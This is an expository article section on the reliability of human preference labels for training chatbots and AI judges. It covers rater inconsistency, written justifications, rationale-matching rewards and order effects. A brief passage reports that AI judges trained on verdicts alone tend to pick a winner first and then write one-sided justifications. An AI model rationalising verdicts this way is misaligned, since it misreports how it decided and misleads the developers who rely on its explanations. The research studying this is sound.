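The same 68% could also have a much less encouraging explanation, as could the agreement rate for HH-RLHF. If raters had a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%, agreement would be 0.36 + (0.64 × 0.5) = 0.68. Asking each question repeatedly would correct most of the errors if preferences were stable, but it would reveal no preference on the pairs where raters flipped a coin.

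Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that all three answers will agree 52% of the time. With five answers, the predictions differ slightly. All five would agree 33% of the time under stable preferences and 40% under the mixture with coin flips. Ten people answering twice provide far too little data to settle the question.

How developers should judge a reward model depends on why people's repeated answers disagree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of people's "much better" choices, and presents this as approaching the 73.9% agreement on the repeats. If the disagreements arise because people without a preference choose at random, 73.9% is about as well as any model could do. But if people have stable preferences and report them imperfectly, 73.9% agreement implies that each answer is right about 85% of the time.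 A perfect model would then match about 85% of the labels, so this one could still improve considerably.

People can also be inconsistent within a single sitting. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked with four chatbots at once, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The ranking and the ratings produced the same favourite in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. The two methods put about 79% of chatbot pairs in the same order. Many of the disagreements may have been near-ties, since the average ratings of the best and worst chatbots were only about nine points apart. The results suggest that the way a developer asks for a preference can change which response wins, though they don't measure whether preferences are stable over time.

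General views about AI look steadier. Almost two years earlier, the same 530 people had written short descriptions of how an AI should behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them these descriptions, 92.0% agreed that they still reflected their preferences. Choice blindness is a reason for caution, because people often accept a statement as their own when it is presented that way. But almost half of the participants edited their description, with an average of 121 character changes. Even if general views are stable, they may not decide close comparisons, because a person who has wanted honest, friendly answers for years can still be unsure which of two such answers is better.

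### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Larger datasets should give a better idea of how common unstable answers are. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots about topics of their choice and rated the responses. For PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts would be, from 0 to 100. The researchers found cases where the same person had rated very similar material more than once, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

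| Dataset | Pairs of similar items | Inconsistent pairs | Typical (median) rater's inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures may overstate how inconsistent people's ratings were. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained identical responses. In the other 71, the person had rated two different responses to nearly the same prompt, and might reasonably have liked one more than the other.

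A bigger problem with the 56.4% is that it seems to come from a separate analysis of 43,933 pairs, not from the 683 in the table. That is about 30 near-duplicate pairs per person, but participants held only about six conversations each, so the analysis probably included competing responses to a single prompt. Raters are supposed to give competing responses different scores. Although this explanation is an inference from the counts, the 56.4% shouldn't be used to estimate how often raters contradict themselves.

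The headline rate for PluriHarms also overstates inconsistency. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. A rater who scored the more harmful prompt 20 points higher would still count as inconsistent. Most ratings were reasonably consistent on the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, with 70.8% within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

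Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had given different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same model. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the cases by what seemed to explain the change.

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
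| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Mistake in doing the task | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's question, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections, rated 63 and 85 |

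These percentages describe only the 44 cases, which were all picked because the scores differed by at least 15 points. They do not mean that 57% of PRISM ratings, or of preference labels in general, are non-attitudes. With so few cases, a single rater can also strongly affect the percentages. If each pair of scores counts as one case, the person who rated the greeting three times supplied three of the 44.

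To sort the cases, Ghafouri and colleagues had to judge what people could plausibly have preferences about. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the change. The link between small talk and non-attitudes is therefore partly a product of the method.

A missed swap in PRISM might not mean that the person lacked a preference, because people didn't rate each response on its own. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an opening turn in which participants saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no visible number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses at each turn.

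A rater might reasonably give a plain greeting a high score next to three refusals and a lower one next to a warmer greeting, so the score could change between conversations if the alternatives did. In later turns, two samples from the same model might even have been identical, and a rater who wanted to pick a winner could have moved one slider up arbitrarily. The design allows both explanations, but checking how many of the 44 cases they cover would require the original records.

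A shift in scores also doesn't necessarily change a preference label. If a greeting gets 50 next to a response rated 40, and 100 next to the same response rated 90, the greeting wins both times. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise within each person's ratings because it is more demanding than a simple ranking. But the alternatives on screen can't explain every score. A 10 for an adequate greeting is odd whatever responses appeared beside it, and the scores of 47 and 1 for a response that just repeated the question look like a lapse of attention.

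Inattention may explain most of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items, and that it varies with the wording and type of content. This is evidence that a few lazy raters aren't the only cause. But careful people also lose focus, probably more often on their third "Hello" than on a question about abortion, so inattention could also vary with the type of content.

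Ghafouri and colleagues accept that better statistical models, such as ones that estimate each rater's reliability, could handle the noise in many constructed preferences. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a developer can reasonably train on. But they argue that non-attitudes need different treatment, because there is no underlying preference for the model to estimate. They add that the inconsistency has a direction, since the less consistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to judge prompts less harmful.

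A richer model could include a term for that lean, so the direction of the lean alone doesn't refute the objection. The harder problem is that developers can't tell from a label alone whether it reflects a real preference or a non-attitude. If raters with no view choose at random, their answers mostly cancel out and the developer has wasted some money. But if they all pick the longer answer because they need some way to decide, their labels look the same as a real preference for long answers. Fitting the labels more closely won't distinguish the two without other evidence.

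### What developers want from raters

How much unstable preferences matter depends on why the developer uses raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they can have some authority of their own to decide how the system should behave.

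Coyne gives InstructGPT as an example of raters extending the designers' judgement. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about difficult cases and favoured rater applicants who agreed with them. A rater's personal taste is largely irrelevant to this kind of work. Someone with no feelings about goldfish poems can still apply an instruction to prefer neat rhymes. An unstable label is therefore a sign that the rater is applying the instructions unevenly. The designers can settle any doubtful case by looking at it themselves, so an altered label is fairly easy to correct once someone finds it.

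If raters are providing evidence about facts, the strength of their preferences hardly matters either. A doctor who correctly identifies the more accurate of two medical answers has produced a good label, even if she would later fail to notice a swap. The value of the labels depends on how often raters are right and whether they make the same mistakes. Guesses by people who don't know the subject are the equivalent of non-attitudes here, and choosing raters with more expertise should reduce them.

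Constructed preferences are a much bigger problem when the developer wants to know what a community thinks. Suppose that raters split 55 to 45 on how a chatbot should discuss euthanasia. The split might reflect a real division of opinion, or just what came to mind as people read those two answers. Coyne recommends keeping the proportions here instead of reducing them to a majority verdict, but doing so preserves the results of guesswork along with real disagreement.

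Sometimes raters have the authority to decide the outcome. In jury learning, one of Coyne's examples, a developer chooses which groups of people should determine a system's verdicts and in what proportions. The labels then work rather like votes, so altering one is like altering a ballot, and the rater's failure to notice doesn't make it more acceptable. The designers can't repair the damage by working out the correct answer themselves, because the raters' decision was supposed to settle the matter.

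A preference formed on the spot may still be acceptable as a vote, since people often vote on questions they have only just considered. A screen design that pushed them towards one answer would be more troubling, because the developer would then be making part of a decision it had claimed to leave to them.

Developers often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. As Coyne points out, a rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the community, and this confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree with each other. It could also make one rater's labels inconsistent. Someone who follows company policy on Monday and their own taste on Thursday will seem to have unstable preferences, even if neither the policy nor their taste changed.

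Coyne mainly recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. A developer might ask specialists which answer is more accurate and a representative sample of the public which tone they prefer. Repeating a few comparisons would then be more informative, because a specialist who changed their answer about accuracy would have been wrong at least once, while someone who changed their answer about tone might have no settled preference.

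## Raters' written reasons as training data

Developers can use raters' written reasons to check that the rater did the job properly, to train a model to write comparisons, or to reward a model when its reasons for a verdict match the ones people gave. The harm from confabulated reasons depends on how the developer uses them.

### Justifications as a check on raters

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA released what they believed was the first public general-purpose preference dataset with human-written justifications. The data vendor Scale AI supplied the raters, and three to five of them judged each task separately. They first scored both responses on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then picked one of seven options: either response could be rated slightly better, better or much better, or both could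 be rated invalid. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted raters to look harder at small differences. Raters wrote their justifications in a free-text box.

Agreement between raters was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each task, then dropped the 10% of tasks where even those were far apart and the 22% that averaged out to a tie, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose to 0.88, but discarding disagreements is bound to raise it.

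The justifications averaged about four sentences, and nearly all of them discussed both responses. The scale required raters to pick a winner, but some then wrote that the two responses were equally good. The label alone would have hidden this. Justifications can therefore serve as quality control even when raters don't know what caused their choices.

A justification can also serve as a second record of the choice. More than 92% of these justifications named the better response by number, so if a software fault later reversed the label, it would no longer match the text. This check fails if the fault occurs before the rater starts writing, because the rater may then defend the wrong response, as some of Wu's participants did.

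Justifications are much less reliable as evidence of what influenced raters. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a language model to classify the topics of the justifications. Correctness came up in 61% of them, stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness in 6%, and agreement with the user or imitation of the user's style in 1.4%. The researchers thought the low figures showed that their guidelines had kept raters focused on substance, even though earlier studies had found that style and flattery substantially influence people's judgements.

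The guidelines told raters to put instruction-following first and correctness second. A rater who liked an answer's friendly tone could easily come to believe the answer was also more accurate, and would then give accuracy as the reason. The 6% figure measures how often raters mentioned style. To measure how often style changed their choices, researchers would need to show people friendly and plain versions of the same answer.

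### Training a model to write justifications

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether the justifications could improve a model's judgement. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to read a prompt and two responses, write a justification, and then name the better response. For comparison, they trained the same model to output only "Response 1" or "Response 2". They tested both versions on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model picks the better of two responses.

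| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Full justifications, one per task | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| Full justifications, up to three per task | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Only the sentence naming the winner | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
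| Only the bare choice | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

The model trained on choices alone did best. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn why one response is better more effectively from the choices themselves than from people's explanations. They warn that the dataset was small (about 6,600 tasks) and general, and that the raters' written reasons had no set format. More data, a different subject or more structured reasons could change the result.

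Most of the gap comes from maths and code, where the model trained on full justifications scored six points lower. It scored two points higher on hard chat, where the task is to pick the better of two decent answers, which is closest to what the raters had been doing. A rater's explanation of why one travel itinerary beats another probably doesn't help a model find a bug in a program. Keeping only the sentence that named the winner barely changed the overall score, so the content of the explanations doesn't seem to have been the main problem, and the result shouldn't be read as evidence that the reasons were confabulated.

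Training on written reasons can also lower accuracy when a machine wrote them and no rater confabulated. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write reasoning for 18 kinds of task and kept only the reasoning that reached the right answer. Compared with training on answers alone, training a small Llama 2 model on this reasoning lowered its accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. It raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four maths datasets, where the reasoning contained the working needed to get the answer. Both models are now old.

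The best model in the NVIDIA study was an ordinary reward model that scored 94.1 without using any justifications. So in 2024 there was little evidence that written reasons were worth paying for as training data.

### Rewarding a model for giving people's reasons

Interest in raters' written reasons revived in 2026 because AI judges can easily reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Developers often train a judge to write a comparison and then choose between two verdicts, and they reward it whenever the verdict matches the human label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' criticisms with those of human raters in cases where the judges had picked the right response. The criticisms failed to match in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

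The human criticisms came from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in which experts compared answers on general topics, science, code and several languages. Another group at the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly from the team that develops the Qwen models, used the same dataset to turn human reasons into a reward (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*). Their method has four steps.

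First, a language model splits the raters' comments into separate points. It keeps specific problems that the text of the responses supports, merges duplicates, and drops anything vague or subjective, such as "Response 2 is better because it's less subjective". It ignores comments that conflict. It may also add detail from the responses to make a vague comment concrete, so the finished list isn't purely the raters' work.

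Second, the AI judge compares the same two responses, listing its own reasons from most to least important before giving a verdict.

Third, another language model matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a broad complaint such as "it ignores the instructions" can't count more than once. Rationale consistency is the total score divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over many pairs.

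One pair of responses in the study was for a user who wanted short adverts for a game called Tips, with the idea "play in advance" and a "count limit 100". The human list had four points: response A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while response B left out "play in advance". OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both agreed with the raters that B was better. But o3 found three of the four points and scored 75%, while o3-mini praised B's emojis and clear labels and scored zero.

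The fourth step computes the reward:

reward = rationale reward × outcome reward

The outcome reward is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise, so good reasons for the wrong verdict get no reward. The rationale reward is higher when reasons that match the human ones come near the top of the judge's list. At each match, the program calculates the fraction of the judge's reasons so far that have matched. It then divides the sum of these fractions by the number of human reasons. If people gave two reasons and the judge lists both first, the reward is (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1. If the judge puts an unmatched reason ahead of them, the reward falls to (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58.

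Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen judge this way and compared them with judges rewarded only for the verdict. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors without being misled by style. JudgeBench contains hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
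| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Training that included reasons raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%, while training on the verdict alone lowered it to 21%. The rise isn't surprising, since the judge trained on the same kind of reasons that the test used. The gains in accuracy are better evidence that the method works, because neither benchmark's score depends on whether the judge's reasons resemble a rater's.

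Consistency improved less on creative writing, from 23.9% to 25.3%, even though the researchers had removed the samples on which raters disagreed, which made the test easier. Chatbots trained with the new judge did better on the creative-writing comparisons in Arena Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, with 69% against 62% for the verdict-only version. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to hidden constraints in the prompts, such as required elements and strict word limits. If so, the judge got better at checking instructions, which is useful but different from learning what people like in a story.

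### Whose reasons set the standard

Most preference datasets contain no written reasons, so researchers have looked for ways to get more use out of the human-written reasons that exist, or to replace them. The methods differ in what they treat as a good reason.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 12,000 human critiques to train a model to predict a checklist of the points a good critique should cover. They then applied its checklists to a larger mixture of data that included 48,000 pairs with no critiques. Their score penalises a misstated point twice as heavily as a missing one. The resulting judges improved on all seven benchmarks tested, including two on writing. The standard still comes from human reasons, but for most pairs it is a model's prediction of what people would have said.

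In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on AI-written explanations. For HelpSteer3, they used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to merge several raters' comments into one reference explanation. For datasets with only labels, they gave Gemini the winning label and had it write an explanation for the choice. The AI judge earned a reward only if it picked the labelled winner and its reasons agreed with the reference.

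Writing a reference from the label is much like explaining a swapped choice, because Gemini receives a decision it didn't make and argues for it. When the label is right, the argument may well be better than what a hurried rater would write. But if the label is reversed, the judge is rewarded only for picking the worse response and defending it.

Lai and colleagues have evidence that reasons matter for later training. Two judges had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but the first gave reasons that disagreed with the reference in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the second. A chatbot trained with the first judge got much worse at its tasks, while one trained with the second kept improving. Across the judges they tested, the share of cases with both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the resulting chatbots,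 compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. They tested only a handful of judges, though, and the one whose chatbot got much worse could account for much of the correlation. The average chatbot score also rose by about two points when they switched from verdict-only training to their method, a more modest result that depends less on one case.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, dropped reference explanations altogether. Their method, called decision-certificate supervision, scores a judge's explanation on three things:

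- whether the text supports its claims and its inferences follow (soundness);
- whether it covers the important differences between the responses (coverage);
- whether its claims add up to the verdict under fixed weights, such as 30% for correctness and 15% for clarity on general questions (decision support).

A language model lists the important differences without seeing the judge's explanation or verdict. The total is the geometric mean of the three scores, so one low score lowers it sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63. Human labels still determine which verdict is correct. When several explanations reach the correct verdict, training favours those with higher scores.

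| Method | Standard for a good reason | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | A list of separate points | Raters' comments, edited by a language model |
| Li and colleagues | A checklist for each pair | A model trained on human critiques |
| Lai and colleagues | A reference explanation | Gemini, using raters' comments or only the label |
| Sun and colleagues | Sound, complete and consistent with the verdict | The two responses, fixed weights and a language model's list of issues |

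Sun and colleagues object that an explanation can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and still contain false claims. Lai and colleagues accept that a pair can have several valid explanations, but think this matters little in practice because strong models from different companies mostly agree with the references. This is only partly reassuring, because the strong model that judged the agreement also wrote the references, and the result could reflect tendencies that such models share.

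*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats different people's explanations for the same label as equally valid. It finds that each person's way of explaining can be recognised from a group of their explanations, but often not from just one. So there may be no single list of human reasons to match. In the reward calculation above, the unmatched reason that lowered the score to 0.58 could have been a good point that no rater happened to make.

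Human reasons can also be doubtful. In one HelpSteer3 example, a user insists that a politician called "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One response says that Geoffrey Howe may have described himself as "mesmerized" by her, but that he meant this metaphorically. The raters faulted the response for not directly refuting the hypnosis claim. They also called the distinction between metaphor and literal claims irrelevant, although the response uses that distinction to refute the claim. A judge that credited the response for the distinction scored zero. The raters had a stronger complaint, that there was no evidence for Howe's remark, but scoring judges by matching their reasons to the raters' gives equal credit for repeating the weaker ones.

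### A reason as a cause and a reason as a criticism

When a rater writes "B is better because it gives clear steps", they claim that the steps led them to choose B. They also claim that B has clear steps and that this is a good thing. Choice blindness undermines the claim about why they chose B but has little bearing on the claims about B itself.

The "list of steps" reason from Wu's experiment couldn't explain the participant's choice, but it accurately described the response on the screen, and such a list might help someone asking for instructions. A developer could reasonably keep this reason when teaching a model to notice useful features of a response, but should discard it when studying what drives people's preferences.

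The adverts for Tips show how this works when someone can check the reason. Suppose a rater preferred response B for its emojis, and counted the characters in response A only when the screen asked for a justification. If the rater sincerely believed that "A breaks the limit" was why they chose B, that reason would be a confabulation. But anyone can count the 119 characters in A's first advert, so the criticism is correct whatever caused the preference, and a judge that learns to count will catch the same fault in other responses.

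Even here, the check depends on how one reads the request. The user wrote "count limit 100" without saying whether this meant characters or words. The four adverts in A total about 65 words, and the first has 95 characters without its hashtags. But two people can argue about these questions from the request and the text, without knowing why the rater clicked on B.

Tone is much harder to check. Wang, Wang and colleagues give the example of two messages to a friend who has lost a job. In one, the writer says "I'm so sorry to hear about your job" and offers to meet for coffee. In the other, the writer says that the company didn't deserve the friend and that everything happens for a reason. The human critic says the second message minimises the friend's pain. An AI judge rates the second message higher for its upbeat energy and describes the first as a little sombre. Both point to words in the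 messages, but they disagree about how those words would feel to the friend, and rereading the messages won't settle that.

A developer can't check the criticism itself, so its value depends much more on where it came from. If the rater really winced at "everything happens for a reason", the criticism is a small piece of evidence about how people react to that phrase. If the rater liked the message, accepted a swap and then found something to object to, the criticism is much weaker evidence. A developer could ask people who have recently lost a job which message they would rather get, but that would collect new preferences rather than verify the old reason.

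Methods that filter out vague and subjective comments sensibly remove many of the reasons that confabulation would make worthless, but they also remove much of what people have to say about tone and taste, where human labels are most useful. This could explain the small gain in consistency on creative writing, although there are other possible explanations, such as the training data containing little fiction.

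A true criticism can also mislead if it gets too much weight. In the Tips example, both responses had faults, and the raters had to decide whether leaving out the name was worse than leaving out "play in advance". The preference label records that decision, which a list of faults doesn't, but the raters may have made it for reasons that nobody wrote down. If raters tend to choose the warmer answer and then cite its accuracy, a judge trained on both the labels and the reasons could learn to do the same.

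A rater may choose a response for its warmth but write that they chose it for its accuracy. A developer who wants raters to apply guidelines that call for accuracy may prefer the written reason to the real one, because it at least describes the standard the rater was supposed to use. The same written reason would mislead a developer who wants to know what the public values, because it would suggest that accuracy drove the choice.

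There is some evidence that human criticisms are useful even when nobody knows why the raters made their choices. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques written by AI judges as right or wrong. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether each critique was right, its answers matched their labels 73% of the time. When Gemini instead compared each critique with the main points of the corresponding human critique, agreement rose to 92%. The sample is tiny, though, and the human critiques may have influenced the labels.

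### Good judgement or plausible defence

A judge model rewarded for giving human reasons could learn to check for the faults that people look for, or it could learn to pick a winner by some shortcut and then write reasons that resemble the ones people write.

A judge model can learn reasons and verdicts separately. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. When they rewarded only the verdicts, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They suspect the judge was often deciding first and justifying afterwards. Rewarding both reduced that share to almost zero, which could reflect better judgement or just more convincing defences of its verdicts.

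The accuracy gains are harder to explain if the judges only learned to write plausible defences. These judges write their reasons before the verdict, and a defence made up to suit a decision shouldn't make the decision more accurate. They probably learned to check more, at least on questions with definite answers.

It is less clear that they needed human reasons to learn this. Sun and colleagues used none, and their 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge still beat its verdict-only version by 2.7 points on RM-Bench and by 3.7 on a strict version of JudgeBench that requires the right verdict in both response orders. Its reasons also became more like human ones. Outside chatbots, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that adding human reasons to a reward model's training roughly doubled or tripled how often three raters preferred the resulting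 behaviour, but a general regularisation term that used no reasons did just as well.

To test whether a judge's reasons matter to its verdicts, Sun and colleagues edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the judge's explanation changed too. Their training raised the share of explanations that adapted from 65% to 89% for a Llama judge, and from 87% to 93% for a Qwen one. A judge could still update its explanation but pick the winner some other way, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish that the explanations reflect how the judge decides.

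The next step is to cut the hashtags from response A in the Tips adverts, so that every advert fits within 100 characters, and measure the verdict as well. If the broken limit was part of why the judge preferred B, it should now pick A more often over repeated runs. It needn't switch completely, since A still lacks the name. If the judge picks B as often as before and cites a different fault, the limit probably never affected its choice.

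A different experiment would show whether confabulated human reasons are worse to train on. A separate panel could decide which response in each pair is better. Researchers would then collect reasons for that response from raters who had picked it and from raters who had picked the other one but accepted a swap. Both groups would defend the same response, but only the first group's reasons could have produced their choices. After removing false claims from both sets of reasons, the researchers would train two otherwise identical judges, one on each set, and test them on new pairs.

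The two judges would probably do about equally well on word limits and factual errors, because a true criticism is equally useful from either group. The test would be more informative on tone and taste. If the judge trained on the first group's reasons predicted a fresh panel's choices better there, that would mean real reasons carry information about what people care about, which convincing substitutes lack. If it did no better, developers could worry less about whether raters know why they chose a response and more about whether what they write is true.

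## Effects of presentation order

The order in which a screen shows two responses can influence which one a rater chooses, whereas in a swap experiment the researcher changes the record after the choice. If raters are unaware of the influence, their written reasons won't mention it, and a developer can't detect it by asking them.

### The stocking experiment

In *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

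Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the full split as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right, which works out to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. The sample is small, but a split this uneven would appear by chance only about once in 70 experiments.

The interpretation is less certain than the result. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that position may have been only one of several causes, so people could have been right that something else mattered more. Nor does position have to explain every choice of the rightmost pair. About 13 people would have picked that pair even if position had made no difference, so position may have decided only about eight of the 21 choices. In that case, the other 13 people had no reason to mention it. But none of the 21 could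 have been right about a difference in quality, because there wasn't one.

It is also unclear why position affected people's choices. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs, as shoppers do. Other studies have found different patterns. Nakajima and colleagues cite a replication with mixed results, a study of socks in which people favoured the right only under time pressure, and a survey of Californian supermarkets in which shoppers took 52% of items from the middle of three rows. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima's group, people using their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost row, while people using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost. The stocking result is therefore a good reason to check for order effects in labelling, but a developer can't use it to predict which response raters will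 favour.

### The lean towards second responses in HelpSteer2

The raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, the NVIDIA dataset with written justifications, leaned slightly towards the second response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, with the rest averaging out to a tie. Excluding ties, Response 2 won 53.3% of the time. Its share was 55.6% when the preference was slight and 51.6% when it was stronger. With about 7,100 decided pairs, chance does not plausibly explain the overall gap.

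Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that raters may have favoured the response they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. Before choosing, the raters had also scored each response's helpfulness, and those scores showed almost the same gap, with Response 2 ahead in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. Better second responses would explain these scores, but the raters could see both responses when scoring, so order could have influenced the scores too. The wider gap for slight preferences also fits both explanations, since order could have swayed close decisions, or the models that more often came second could have been only slightly better.

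*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the next dataset in the series, reports an average of −0.003 across more than 40,000 preferences, on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better). Preferences for code leaned towards the first response (−0.128), while those in the other three categories leaned slightly towards the second. This adds to the doubt about whether raters simply favour whatever they read last, because preferences for code should then have leaned towards the second response too. Raters may read code differently, or the 17 models that wrote the responses may have been unevenly spread between the two positions.

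*PerSo* (2026) had a similar problem with human answers to questions about persuasion. The correct answer came second in most of the items people saw, so *PerSo* cautions against reading their choices as evidence of position bias.

### Studies that randomised or reversed the order

Researchers have to randomise the order or show each pair both ways round to separate the effect of order from that of quality. The largest order effect comes from *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which showed programmers two suggestions for completing their code, one above the other, in random order. The programmers accepted the top suggestion in 86% of 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. Differences in model quality can't explain this, because each model was equally likely to be on top.

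The keyboard shortcuts might explain some of the preference for the top suggestion. Users pressed Tab to accept the top suggestion and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. Chi and colleagues argue that people weren't just hitting the easier key, since they took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion and nine to accept the bottom one. But six seconds is long enough to read one short suggestion, find it good enough and ignore the other. When the two suggestions were very similar, people took longer to accept the bottom one but no longer to accept the top one, which suggests that many who chose the top one hadn't compared them closely. These users were trying to get on with their programming and weren't being paid to compare suggestions, so the effect is probably much smaller among paid raters.

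Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) found little effect of presentation order in *PARIKSHA*. They paid people across India to compare chatbot answers in ten Indian languages, placed each model equally often in each position, and repeated 10% of the comparisons (about 2,000) with the answers in reverse order. On average, more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, and neither position had an advantage. But the conditions favoured consistent verdicts. Three raters judged each comparison and the majority decided, which hides inconsistency by a single rater. The 30 models also ranged from GPT-4o to small models that wrote poor Indian-language text, so many of the choices must have been easy.

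The evidence in Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023) is hard to use. They had GPT-4 write good and deliberately flawed answers to 40 questions, and 377 crowd workers judged every pair in both orders. Wu and Aji call the crowd workers almost unbiased about order in their introduction, but describe a notable preference for the first answer in their analysis. Twenty better-qualified raters leaned towards the second answer, but they judged a sample of only 200 comparisons, so the better answer could have come second more often by chance.

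In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), 75 crowd workers each judged 15 pairs in both orders. On average, they picked the same position both times for 20% of pairs, counting only the more common of the two positions. Someone choosing at random would pick the first response both times for 25% of pairs and the second both times for another 25%. Without the figure for the less common position, the 20% could reflect either a real lean toward one position or ordinary inconsistency.

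The direction of the effect differs between these studies, and the one very large effect comes from an unusual interface. A developer would have to measure the effect in its own labelling task.

### Adding order to the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model can include order as an extra term, b. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a version in which a positive b favours the first response. With the sign reversed, so that a positive b favours the second, the formula is:

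P(second preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(second) − r(first) + b))

When b is 0, this is the ordinary model. If every pair in HelpSteer2 were evenly matched and order explained the whole gap, b would be the natural logarithm of 41.6/36.5, or about 0.13. This value describes order bias in the pooled judgment of three raters, not in any one rater's judgment.

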